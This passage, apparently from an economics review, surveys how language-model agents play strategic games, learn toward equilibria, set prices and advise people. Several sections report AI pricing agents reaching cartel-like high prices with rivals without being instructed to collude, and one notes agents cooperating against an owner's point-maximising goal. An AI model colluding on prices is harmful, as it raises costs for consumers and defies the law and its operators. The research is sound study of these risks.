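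Larger and newer models do better in unfamiliar games. Zhang and Sarkar built four games in which nearly every level from 0 to 10 has its own best action, and tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one game, two players each request a number from 50 to 70 and receive the amount they request. A player gets a bonus of 24 for requesting exactly 2 less than the other player, or 8 for requesting exactly 1 less. Level 0 requests 70, level 1 requests 68, and so on down to 50 at level 10. The models either received a description of the opponent's level or saw 30 of its past moves, which contained some random variation. The table gives the range of the four models' accuracy.

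| Game | Told the opponent's level | Shown 30 past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting a number | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing a sum by simultaneous demands | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

When told the opponent's level, Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score in each game, but it was off by at most one level in at least 91% of cases. It calculated each best response correctly but took the wrong number of steps. Such an error can still reduce a player's earnings substantially. If the opponent requests 60, the best response is 58, which earns 82. A player who stops one level short also requests 60 and earns 60, which is 27% less.

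In the auctions in *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), GPT-5 made no bidding errors when it derived the solution formally. In 145 of its plans, Claude Sonnet 5 used the formula for a different auction, the first-price auction, in which bidders should bid less than their value, and bid \$8.81 too low on average.

The retrieval account therefore fits small models much better than larger ones, which can compute best responses in games they have probably never seen. The larger models' main weakness is predicting what the opponent will do. This weakness matters for equilibrium models because, as Aumann and Brandenburger showed, players who maximise utility reliably reach an equilibrium only if their beliefs about one another are also correct.

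### Random choices and hidden cards

In some games a player must be unpredictable. Suppose the row player wins 300 if the players choose Top and Left, and 100 if they choose Bottom and Right. The column player wins 100 in the other two cases. In equilibrium the column player chooses Left a quarter of the time, because Top and Bottom are then equally good for the row player.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests newer models on a game of this type. As the column player, Claude Haiku 5.5 stated its equilibrium probabilities correctly in 17 of 20 replies but didn't use them to randomise. It chose Left ten times because that would raise the two players' joint earnings, and Right ten times, mainly because Right had the higher probability. Always taking the likelier action defeats the purpose of mixing, since an opponent can predict it. Overall, the model chose Left more often than it would in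 equilibrium.

Games with hidden cards also require players to update their beliefs. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, examined every decision that three older models with 12 to 14 billion parameters made in five such games, including two simplified forms of poker. In a separate prompt, the models estimated what the opponent was hiding. On average, their estimates were further from the correct probabilities for an equilibrium opponent than if they had never updated. Between 39% and 53% of their actions were best responses to their own stated beliefs, compared with 36–38% for random choices. The two prompts described the opponent differently, which may explain part of the mismatch between beliefs and actions. These results may not carry over to stronger models, because none of the three was a reasoning model and Yamin and colleagues' medical tests found only small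 gaps between beliefs and actions in the strongest models.

*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) tested more capable models on full-scale poker. Seven models played 1,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em across 50 tournaments. Claude Opus 4.6 won \$15,730 in chips and Kimi K2 lost \$12,558, while the models in third to sixth place were statistically tied. The share of pots that each model voluntarily entered ranged from 14.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 32.0% for GPT-5.4. These shares would have been about the same if all seven had followed the same equilibrium strategy. Poker with seven players can have many equilibria, and Singla and colleagues did not compute one, so the results don't show how much each model could have gained by playing differently.

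### Similar competitors, very different cooperators

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 25 models from seven developers, 38 games and 826,990 decisions. Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played against one another, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The other nine were leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and played only against the fixed strategies, once in each setting.

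The models behaved similarly in games of coordination and competition. Their coordination rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, and their scores on an index of competitiveness from 0.28 to 0.38. Affonso concludes that leading models share a basic strategic competence. He also reports that the models came close to theoretical benchmarks in matching pennies and in auctions where bidding one's true value is best. But similar scores alone don't show that the models play close to equilibrium, because they could all depart from it in the same way.

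At least one benchmark in the study is also wrong. Two players each request between \$11 and \$20. The player who requests less receives that amount and the other gets nothing, but if they request the same amount, they split the money. Affonso gives the equilibrium as \$15 each, but either player could then do better by requesting \$14. The only equilibrium without randomisation is \$11 each.

Cooperation varied far more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates combine ten games, four of them versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Part of the gap may come from the opponents, since Opus faced only fixed strategies, many of which reward cooperation, while GPT-5 Nano also faced other models. But the table shows that the two also responded very differently to the same behaviour. Each column gives the percentage of cooperative choices, and the last two columns cover games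 of ten rounds.

| Model | Overall | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The final round is the most informative because a selfish player no longer has a reason to protect its reputation. Before then, cooperating to keep a good reputation can be rational even for a selfish player, as Kreps and colleagues showed. Gemini 3 Pro behaved much as their theory predicts, cooperating in about half of its games up to round nine and in none in round ten. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 56–59% of final rounds, compared with 10–20% for people in similar experiments.

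Cooperation also changed greatly between generations. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. Neither trend held across the developer's whole range. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, and cooperation fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An economist who measured how often a model cooperates would therefore need to measure it again after every update.

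Tests of later models have so far mostly covered one-shot games. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026) reports that eight of nine models defected essentially every time in a standard one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest. A one-shot game is like the last round of a repeated game, but with no history, so the cooperation Affonso observed may depend on what happened earlier in the game or on the wording of the prompts.

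### Playing against a copy

To test for a Nash equilibrium, one changes a single player's choice and holds the others' fixed. This test is less natural when the players are copies of one model, because whatever leads one copy to cooperate will probably lead the others to cooperate too.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues told each of 13 models to maximise its own reward in one-shot games against a copy of itself, with no communication. A pair scored 0 if it earned as much as in the worst symmetric equilibrium, and 1 if it earned the best possible joint payoff. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four types and 0.47–0.60 in the other three, which included the prisoner's dilemma.

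Agents that beat this benchmark have often only reached a better equilibrium. In one example, the benchmark gives two agents 1.2 each, while choosing the same action earns them 3 and 2 and is also a Nash equilibrium. A high score requires non-equilibrium play only in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where a selfish player always earns more by defecting.

Sinishaw and colleagues relate their results to superrationality, the idea that players who know they reason alike should expect to make the same choice. In the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who believes its opponent will match its choice with probability $c$ expects $3c$ from cooperating and $c + 5(1-c)$ from defecting. It should cooperate if $c$ is at least 5/7, or about 71%. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, six of the nine models switched to full cooperation when the prompt put their similarity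 to the opponent somewhere between 60% and 80%. This range includes the 71% threshold, but that may be a coincidence because a similarity score is different from a probability of matching. Two models didn't fit the pattern. A newer GPT model always defected, and a Claude model cooperated most at 80% similarity but never cooperated above that level.

Similarity is a disadvantage when players need to choose differently, such as when two sellers would both do better in separate markets. Three of Google's open Gemma models scored below −0.5 in such games, close to the worst possible outcome. An economist who uses Nash equilibrium to model many copies of one AI agent can therefore make wrong predictions even if each copy reasons well, because the copies' choices may not be independent.

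### Is last-round cooperation a mistake or a different goal?

A player who cares about the opponent can have good reason to cooperate in a last round. Suppose its utility is its own points plus $w$ times the opponent's. With the payoffs above, its utilities are:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $3 + 3w$ | $5w$ |
| Defect | $5$ | $1 + w$ |

Suppose a player values each of its opponent's points at $w$ times one of its own. Cooperating is then better against a cooperator if $w$ is above 2/3, and against a defector if $w$ is above 1/4, so cooperating is rational against any opponent if $w$ is above 2/3.

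This kind of altruism does not explain Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour well. Any $w$ high enough to make it cooperate with cooperators would also make it cooperate with defectors, but it cooperated after only 4.5% of defections. It could have been punishing defectors in early rounds to encourage better behaviour later. That motive disappears in the last round, but Affonso does not report separately how the models treated cooperators and defectors in that round.

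A dislike of unequal outcomes fits better. Suppose a player loses $\beta$ units of utility for each point of difference between the two payoffs. Against a cooperator, it gets 3 from cooperating and $5 - 5\beta$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $\beta$ is above 0.4. Against a defector, it gets $-5\beta$ from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it always defects. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) includes altruism and a concern about inequality in its utility function and estimates them together with the imprecision of a model's choices.

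If any utility function is allowed, no single choice can show that an agent is irrational. Affonso found that LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated more often after the opponent defected (22.2%) than after the opponent cooperated (14.3%), and writes that no known strategy matches this pattern. But a player who expects opponents to repeat their last move, and whose weight $w$ on the opponent's payoff is between 1/4 and 2/3 of the weight on its own, would maximize its utility by cooperating with defectors and defecting against cooperators. Few people would conclude from this that LLaMA is a rational and moderate altruist without independent evidence of its goals.

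*Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) reverses the payoffs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so that a player has reason to switch to defection whether it cares about its own results or the other player's. GPT-4o defected in only 35% of first rounds with a reasoning step and 70% without one. Mistral-Nemo, another older model, defected in at most 15%. Both models treated the game as the standard prisoner's dilemma and often played its usual strategy without checking the payoffs, which is a mistake under either goal.

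A finer test would use the four versions of the prisoner's dilemma in Affonso's study, where a player facing a cooperator earns 3 points by cooperating and 4, 5, 6 or 7 by defecting. An altruist who expects cooperation should cooperate in the last round only if $w$ is above 1/3, 2/3, 1 or 4/3 respectively. A model with $w = 0.8$ would cooperate in the first two versions and defect in the others. If a model's choices followed this kind of pattern, and the same $w$ also predicted how much it gave away in other games, economists would have good reason to treat its cooperation as the pursuit of a goal. A model that cooperated equally often in all four versions would look more like one following a habit.

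A model's explanations are weaker evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 often mentioned fairness and mutual benefit, and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned joint earnings, but a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its choice. Instructions help more because they supply a standard for judging the result. If an owner tells an agent to earn as many points as possible, and the agent cooperates in the last round with an opponent who also cooperates, it earns 3 points instead of 5. The owner loses 40% of the points available in that round, even if some other utility function describes the agent's choice well. Affonso planned to test prompts with different goals but did not run them on a large scale.

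## Does repeated interaction bring AI agents to an equilibrium, and to which one?

An agent that plays badly at first may improve with experience. In Zhang and Sarkar's tests, capable language models could compute best responses but often mispredicted an opponent after seeing 30 of its moves. If hundreds of moves are enough for accurate prediction, repeated play might lead such agents to an equilibrium they would miss in a single game. Economists have proved several theorems in which repeated play leads to equilibrium. The assumptions about the agents and the equilibria reached differ between theorems, and some theorems allow a great many outcomes.

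### Learning what opponents will do

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer considered players who repeat a game indefinitely. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule after every round, and plays a best response to them. A strategy specifies a move for every possible history of play, so an opponent who changes its moves as it learns is still following one fixed strategy, which the others can try to work out.

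The theorem requires beliefs to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that players give some probability to every event that could actually happen. Suppose the opponent's strategy is deterministic and a player initially gives it a probability of only 1 in 1,000. Each time the opponent makes a move that the player thought at most 50% likely, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability the player gives to the true strategy. A probability can't exceed 1, so this can happen at most nine times. Once the players' forecasts are accurate, their best responses to those forecasts are close to best responses to what the others actually do, and play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

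Without a grain of truth, a player may never learn to predict its rival. Suppose a seller believes that its rival sets a high or low price each day by tossing a coin of unknown bias, but the rival actually alternates between the two prices. The seller's forecast will settle at 50% for each price and stay there, even though the pattern is very simple.

John Nachbar showed in 1997 that the theorem's requirements can conflict. Players often can't both keep a grain of truth and respond optimally after every possible history, because the best response to a player's beliefs may be a strategy that the opponent has ruled out. In matching pennies, for example, a player who can predict the other's next move will win, so the other does better by making a move that the first player doesn't expect. In 2022, Thomas Norman avoided this problem for many games by requiring players to predict and respond well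 only along the path that play actually takes.

### Learning from regret

Players can also learn without modelling their opponents. Suppose a player looks back over $T$ rounds and picks out those in which it chose action $a$. Its regret for not having chosen $b$ in those rounds is the extra payoff it would have earned, averaged over all $T$ rounds, if the others' moves had stayed the same:

$$R_i(a \to b) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t:\,a_i^t = a}\big[u_i(b, a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a, a_{-i}^t)\big]$$

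Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2000 that all such regrets vanish if every player follows a simple rule: switch to other actions with probabilities proportional to regret. But vanishing regret leads to correlated equilibrium, a broader concept than Nash equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium is a set of probabilities for combinations of actions. If a mediator uses these probabilities to draw a combination and privately tells each player their part, nobody can gain by disobeying. If the mediator instead draws combinations as often as they occurred in the $T$ rounds, $R_i(a \to b)$ is what player $i$ would gain by playing $b$ whenever told to play $a$. So when no player has any regret, the frequencies from those rounds form a correlated equilibrium.

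Suppose two firms choose between technical standards A and B. If both choose A, firm 1 earns 2 and firm 2 earns 1. If both choose B, the profits are reversed, and if they choose differently, neither earns anything. Firms that both choose A one day and B the next have no regret and earn 1.5 each on average. No Nash equilibrium of the one-day game produces this pattern, because firms that randomised independently would sometimes choose differently.

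Regret ignores how opponents would have reacted to a different move, so it doesn't account for the threats that can sustain cooperation. In the two-firm output market, a member of the cartel could have gained 2.25 in any round by producing 4.5 instead of 3, so its regret stays at 2.25 a round. Firms whose regret vanishes therefore can't sustain this cartel. Tran and Yu (2026) point out in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that Hartline and colleagues (2024) use regret to audit algorithms for collusion.

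### Agents that sample from their beliefs

Kalai and Lehrer's players always maximise expected utility, whereas language models choose their words partly at random. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, therefore replaces the maximiser with an agent that randomly picks one hypothesis about its opponent's strategy and plays the best response to it. The probability of picking a hypothesis equals the agent's degree of belief in it.

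If the agent gives probability $p_k$ to hypothesis $k$, and payoffs range from 0 to 1, it loses at most

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

compared with a best response to its beliefs as a whole. This is the probability that two draws from its beliefs would differ. An agent that is 90% sure of one hypothesis and gives 10% to another loses at most 0.18. At 99% the limit is about 0.02, so the randomness does little harm once the agent has learned whom it is facing. Kang proves that play will eventually stay as close as one likes to what some epsilon-equilibrium of the remaining game would produce, under these assumptions:

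- Each agent considers a finite menu of strategies for its opponents, and the true one is on it.
- Play eventually rules out every strategy on the menu that would call for a different response from the true one.
- Each agent carries out the plan it selects.
- The game is outside a class that Norman called MM\*.

In an MM\* game, every player does worse by announcing a fixed action, to which opponents then respond in their own interest, than by facing opponents who try to minimise its payoff but can't see its response in advance. Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors are examples. In matching pennies, a player who announces heads loses 1, while an opponent trying to minimise the player's payoff can only hold it to an average of 0. The prisoner's dilemma is not an MM\* game, because a player who announces defection gets 1, which is also the least that an opponent can hold them to. The theorem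 therefore doesn't cover many contests in which players need to be unpredictable. It also doesn't limit how long convergence takes.

Kang tested the theory on two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, in five games. These were the prisoner's dilemma, a coordination game in which the players prefer different outcomes, a game of store promotions, one about a helper whose aid tempts the recipient to shirk, and a "lemons" game between a buyer and a seller who may supply poor quality. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, with a 75% chance of continuing after each further round, and Kang ran it 20 times with each of three decision rules:

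- **Direct choice:** the model picks an action with its reasoning switched off.
- **Predict, then act:** the model predicts the opponent's next move and then picks an action.
- **Sampling:** the model names one strategy that the opponent may be following, and a procedure simulates possible plans against it and chooses the best.

The table shows how often play in rounds 190–200 matched an equilibrium. The "cooperative path" is a specific equilibrium, or a similar cooperative benchmark, that Kang described in the prompt. In the last two rows, the agents did not know the payoffs and saw only noisy observations of their own payoffs.

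| Test | Direct choice | Predict, then act | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium action | 100% in four games, 0% in lemons | 100% | 100% |
| Cooperative path | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Any equilibrium action, payoffs unknown | 69–100% | 60–100% | 90.5–100% |
| Cooperative path, payoffs unknown | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

The first test is lenient because both mutual cooperation and mutual defection count as successes in the prisoner's dilemma, so two agents choosing at random would pass half the time. The second test is much harder, but the prompt told the agents to expect the opponent to follow the cooperative strategy. Under the sampling rule, the model also only had to recognise a strategy from a menu that Kang had designed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and the procedure around it did the optimising. The experiment is good evidence that developers can build a converging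 agent around a modest model, but much weaker evidence that models will converge when left to plan for themselves.

### Agents that fail to adapt

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested whether five commercial models respond to incentives and to what their partners do. They used a game in which six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ends below 120, everyone loses their remaining units with a known probability. The group does best on average by paying nothing when this risk is below 50%, and by reaching exactly 120 when it is above 50%, for instance by paying a total of 20 each.

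In groups of copies of the same model, agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid about 18 to 21 units each, whether the risk was 10% or 90%. All the models except GPT-5.6 Luna also paid when the risk was zero, which cost them money and helped nobody. This was partly because the prompt did not state a goal. When told that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku and Gemini paid almost nothing at zero risk. Even with that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna switched from paying little at 10% risk to paying a full share at 90%.

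The researchers also had each model play with five scripted partners. The models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the optimum was the equal share that they usually paid anyway. An agent that doesn't know its partners are following scripts may have good reason to pay early on to see how they respond. But once the target is out of reach, no belief about partners can justify paying. With partners who never paid, Qwen3-235B still wasted 12.1 units per game after that point and Grok 4.20 wasted 11.1, while the other three models wasted at most 0.2. Arithmetic errors may explain some of this waste, because the prompt didn't show the running total.

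Ten rounds are too few to test a theorem about the long run, but the results cast doubt on one of its assumptions, that agents act on what they have learned. In separate questions, several of the models correctly identified which option had the higher payoff at each level of risk, yet the amounts they paid hardly changed. More rounds would give such agents better information but might not change their behaviour.

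### Rationality does not pick the equilibrium

The same game shows that predicting convergence is not enough to predict the outcome, because rational players could settle on any of many equilibria. At a risk of 90%, one equilibrium is for nobody to pay, which leaves each player with 4 units on average. Another is for everyone to pay 20 and keep 20. Any unequal split that adds up to exactly 120 is also an equilibrium, as long as nobody pays more than 36.

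Indefinite repetition creates many more equilibria. Suppose the two firms in the output market value next round's profit at $\delta$ times this round's, and each threatens to produce 4 forever if the other breaks their agreement. Agreeing to produce 3 each earns 18 a round. Cheating earns 20.25 once and 16 in every later round, so the cartel is an equilibrium if

$$18 \ge (1-\delta)\,20.25 + \delta\,16$$

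which holds when $\delta$ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53. At that level of patience, the same threat can support every price from the one-round equilibrium of 4 up to the cartel price of 6. An economist who knows only that the firms are patient and rational can't say which of these prices they will charge.

Something other than rationality has to select the outcome, and for the models in the shared-pool game it seems to be a habit of splitting the target equally. When the risk is high, this habit leads to a good but fragile equilibrium. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but five copies and one Qwen3-235B, which tended to stop contributing in the last round, reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

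Instructions can also determine which outcome agents reach. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had Gemini Pro agents play a Cournot-like output game and a bidding game for a shared resource. Agents told to maximise profit in the current round converged to the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to maximise total profit over several rounds changed their actions slowly, and their behaviour depended on their random first moves. In the bidding game, agents reached the best joint outcome after they were told in a prompt that everyone would gain by bidding less and were advised to punish anyone who exploited this.

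### How pricing agents reach high prices

Pricing is the most studied case. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated competing sellers that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each agent keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run profit from charging price $a$ when the sellers' most recent prices were $s$. After earning profit $\pi$ and reaching a new situation $s'$, it updates the estimate:

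$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much weight new experience gets. An agent usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random, less often over time. No theorem guarantees that two such agents will settle, because each faces a market that keeps changing as the other learns. In practice they did settle, typically after hundreds of thousands of rounds, at prices well above the one-round Nash equilibrium and somewhat below the monopoly level.

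Language models get there much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit and no mention of collusion. They ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. The first repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, while the second encouraged riskier experiments and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, but significantly higher with the first, which also brought profits close to a monopolist's. They report in a 2026 revision that the results also hold for GPT-5.2.

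The outcome also depends on the agents' characteristics and their owners' other instructions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of identical, patient language models kept prices high, but differences between the agents weakened the effect. A simple instruction to avoid collusion pushed prices below the one-round equilibrium, to about \$1.03–1.05, close to cost, so the agents gave up profit they could have earned without colluding.

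### Punishment or too little exploration?

The two-firm cartel is an equilibrium only because each firm would punish the other for cheating. To test for this, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained agent to cut its price for a single round. The rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to their old prices. The researchers concluded that the high prices came from strategies that reward cooperation and punish defection, not from a failure to optimise.

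Other economists suspect such a failure. Hadfield and Koh describe work suggesting that algorithms explore too little, give up on competitive strategies too early, and fall into a "learning trap". John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that high prices could depend on how the algorithms learn. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the difference comes from how the algorithms explore, and that those that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies.

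Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the 2020 experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents and then switched off learning. A one-round price cut provoked the rival, and the cut lost money in 92% of pairs. But they also calculated each agent's most profitable plan against its partner, including plans that kept undercutting. Switching to that plan would have raised an agent's profit by 17.5% on average, and in all but one pair at least one agent could have gained. In five pairs that trained until their behaviour was stable, as in the original experiment, the average gain was 10.4%.

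Other tests also gave evidence against deliberate punishment. In 960 pairs, an agent cut its price after its partner had *raised* its own. Of the agents matched with a partner that would cooperate until the first price cut and then retaliate forever, 77% undercut it within four rounds. When agents played partners from other training runs, their average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13 on a scale where 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price.

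According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the original study found that agents lost only 0.2% on average by not making the best single change to their play. The two figures are compatible because a series of changes can improve an agent's payoff even when no single change does. The same kind of agent can therefore look almost perfectly rational or substantially irrational, depending on whether the economist considers single changes or series of changes.

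For language models, Tran and Yu copied markets partway through a run, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's response with the original. They used reinforcement learning to train two versions of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, one against a rival that copied its last price and the other against a rival that often undercut it. When each version then played against itself, both charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so prices and profits alone could not distinguish them. But the first version ignored a 10% price cut, so undercutting it would have been profitable. The second matched the cut in full, which made undercutting unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

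Of the nine untrained models that Tran and Yu tested on pricing, only GPT-5.2 punished rivals, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. In six of seven set-ups with other models, multiplying the currency unit by ten changed how high prices were relative to the equilibrium. That shouldn't happen in any equilibrium, and it suggests that the models were anchoring on the numbers in the prompt.

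These findings weaken part of Fish and colleagues' evidence for punishment. In their study, an agent's price tended to follow its rival's earlier price, but Tran and Yu got the same pattern from a model with no objective beyond the current round. Fish and colleagues also found that agents set higher prices when sentences about avoiding price wars were inserted into their plans. This is good evidence that concern about price wars keeps prices up, but it doesn't show that a rival would start one. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars in Tran and Yu's tests never waged one.

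What happens when one firm buys a better pricing agent depends on why the price is high. If the rival's punishment makes every form of undercutting unprofitable, the better agent will have no reason to cut its price. If the price is high only because neither agent has tried the right series of cuts, the better agent may find those cuts and undercut its rival. A forecast that treats the existing agents as rational would then miss the fall in price, even if its earlier predictions were correct.

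## Does advice from an AI bring a person closer to rational choice?

People who hear an AI's advice before they decide usually do better than people who decide alone. Researchers call this augmentation. They call it synergy only when the combination also does better than the AI alone, and on average experiments have not found synergy. In most of these experiments, the person made every final decision rather than delegating it to the AI.

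Whether a person and an AI achieve synergy does not settle whether the pair is approximately rational. If the person is right 55% of the time, the AI 60%, and the two together 65%, they achieve synergy but are still wrong 35% of the time. If the AI is right 99% of the time and the person 97%, the pair can be close to optimal without synergy.

### When the person and the AI disagree

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for how often an advised person is right about a yes-or-no question. Let $p_H$ be the person's accuracy alone and $p_{AI}$ the AI's. When the two disagree, the person takes right advice with probability $h$ and wrong advice with probability $f$. If their errors are independent and the person never abandons an answer that the AI shares, the person's final accuracy is

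$$p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})(1-f) + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,h$$

The three terms cover the cases in which the person and the AI are both right, the person is right and rejects wrong advice, and the person is wrong but follows correct advice.

Suppose the person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. If, when they disagree, the person takes 60% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, the final accuracy is about 82.2%. Both are right in 59.5% of cases, the person rejects wrong advice in another 7.35%, and the person is corrected by the AI in another 15.3%. This is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. If the person instead takes 80% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, accuracy rises to 88.3%, which is better than either alone.

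A person with AI advice does better than the AI alone only if the person corrects more of the AI's mistakes than they introduce. In this example, the person is right and the AI wrong in 10.5% of cases, and the AI is right and the person wrong in 25.5%. Someone who takes 20% of wrong advice must therefore take more than 67% of right advice to improve on the AI.

People fall far short of this. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted them, people accepted 34% of correct advice and rejected 80% of incorrect advice. At those rates, the person in the example would be right only 76.6% of the time. In the datasets themselves, people ended up with the right answer in only about half of the disagreements, whereas always following the AI would have made them right in about 62%.

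Berger and colleagues distinguish two faults. People are poor at telling right advice from wrong, and they are too reluctant to take advice of any kind. The reluctance does particular harm when the AI is much better than the person. In one dataset, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so people would have done much better just by taking more of its advice.

A different procedure avoids both faults. A person and an AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. This procedure beat ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, though it needed the second person in 22–49% of cases.

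Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a condition for synergy that doesn't require the person's and the AI's errors to be independent. If the person never abandons an answer that the AI shares, the pair is more accurate than either member alone exactly when the person is right more often than not both in overruling the AI and in giving way to it. They examined seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw a real or simulated AI's diagnosis, and then made a final one. The table gives percentages calculated from their counts.

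| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Right advice taken | Wrong advice refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76 | 80 | 77 | 16 | 91 |
| Heart traces | 59 | 70 | 66 | 41 | 86 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73 | 83 | 78 | 37 | 85 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78 | 81 | 80 | 34 | 85 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83 | 80 | 84 | 34 | 78 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77 | 73 | 80 | 77 | 64 |
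| Spinal X-rays | 79 | 78 | 88 | 81 | 90 |

Synergy appeared only in the three tasks where the clinicians were at least slightly better than the AI. In the other four, the clinicians refused at least 85% of wrong advice but took at most 41% of right advice, so they lost accuracy mainly by sticking to their own answers. Campagner and colleagues call these four cases a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI makes people rely on it too much and stop correcting it, which doesn't fit well with these rates.

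Even a person who judged advice perfectly could add little if they and the AI made the same mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, on questions about factual knowledge, long documents and deception. The AI was right on 68.9% of the questions, and a majority of the people were right on 49.9%. If their errors had been independent, the people would have been right and the AI wrong on about 16% of the questions, but this happened on only 8.9%. Using each side's confidence to choose between the two answers raised accuracy to just 69.3%.

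Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong.

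### What hundreds of experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known summary of the evidence, combines 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, human-AI combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better working alone, the person or the AI.

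The shortfall depended on the task and on whether the person or the AI was stronger. When people chose among fixed options, the combinations did 0.27 worse than the better member. When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the combinations did 0.19 better, but this estimate came from only 34 results and the difference could be due to chance. When the AI was stronger, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone, and when the person was stronger, it did 0.46 better than the person alone.

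One of the experiments shows the contrast by using the same design and an equally accurate AI for two tasks. When people judged hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with advice from the AI, which was right 73% of the time. When they classified birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice, while the AI was again right 73% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

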